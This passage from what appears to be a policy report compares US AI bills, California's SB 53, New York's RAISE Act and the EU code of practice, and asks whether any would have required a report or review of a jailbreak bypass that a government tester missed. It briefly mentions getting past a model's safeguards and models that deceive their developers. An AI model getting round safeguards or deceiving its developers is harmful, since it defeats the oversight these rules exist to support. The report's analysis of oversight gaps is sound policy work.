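| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senators Hawley and Blumenthal) | Developers above a computing threshold must submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release | Bill before the Senate |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representative Lieu and others) | The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut down a model in some emergencies | Bill before the House |
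| Trahan–Obernolte draft | Would override state AI laws for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws | Draft, September 2026 |
| Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer proposal | Broad AI safety legislation | Outline, November 2026 |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the bill's sponsors were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI legislation. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau and colleagues.

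Roll Call reported on the shutdown bill in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) and on the three-year override of state laws in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) covered the Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The newest proposal is in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

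AI bills were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do the most to change who tests models, since it would put a mandatory programme outside the NSA. But like an extra assessor, that programme might not have caught Amazon's bypass. The shutdown power might not have applied either, because Lieu says his bill is meant to prevent "catastrophic harm", and the public evidence about the bypass falls well short of that.

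### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

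New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules and a shorter reporting deadline. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks and goes further on outside testing than the state laws do.

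| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside evaluation | Review after a missed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclosure only | No specific duty |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | No mandatory audit | No specific duty |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Usually required, with exceptions | Analysis of the cause after a serious incident; some near misses also call for a review of the safety framework |

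Amazon's bypass would probably not have triggered a report under California's SB 53, because a jailbreak that reveals minor software flaws does not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways.

The EU code comes closest to requiring a review of a missed flaw. After a serious incident, the developer must report what caused it, including any way someone got around the safeguards. The bypass caused no known harm, so it would probably not count as a serious incident. Anthropic might have had to review its safety framework if the bypass counted as a near miss that suggested the model's risks were unacceptable, but on Anthropic's own evidence about weaker models, it did not count as one.

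All three sets of rules apply to developers. None of them requires a government tester that discovers it missed a jailbreak to report or review the miss.
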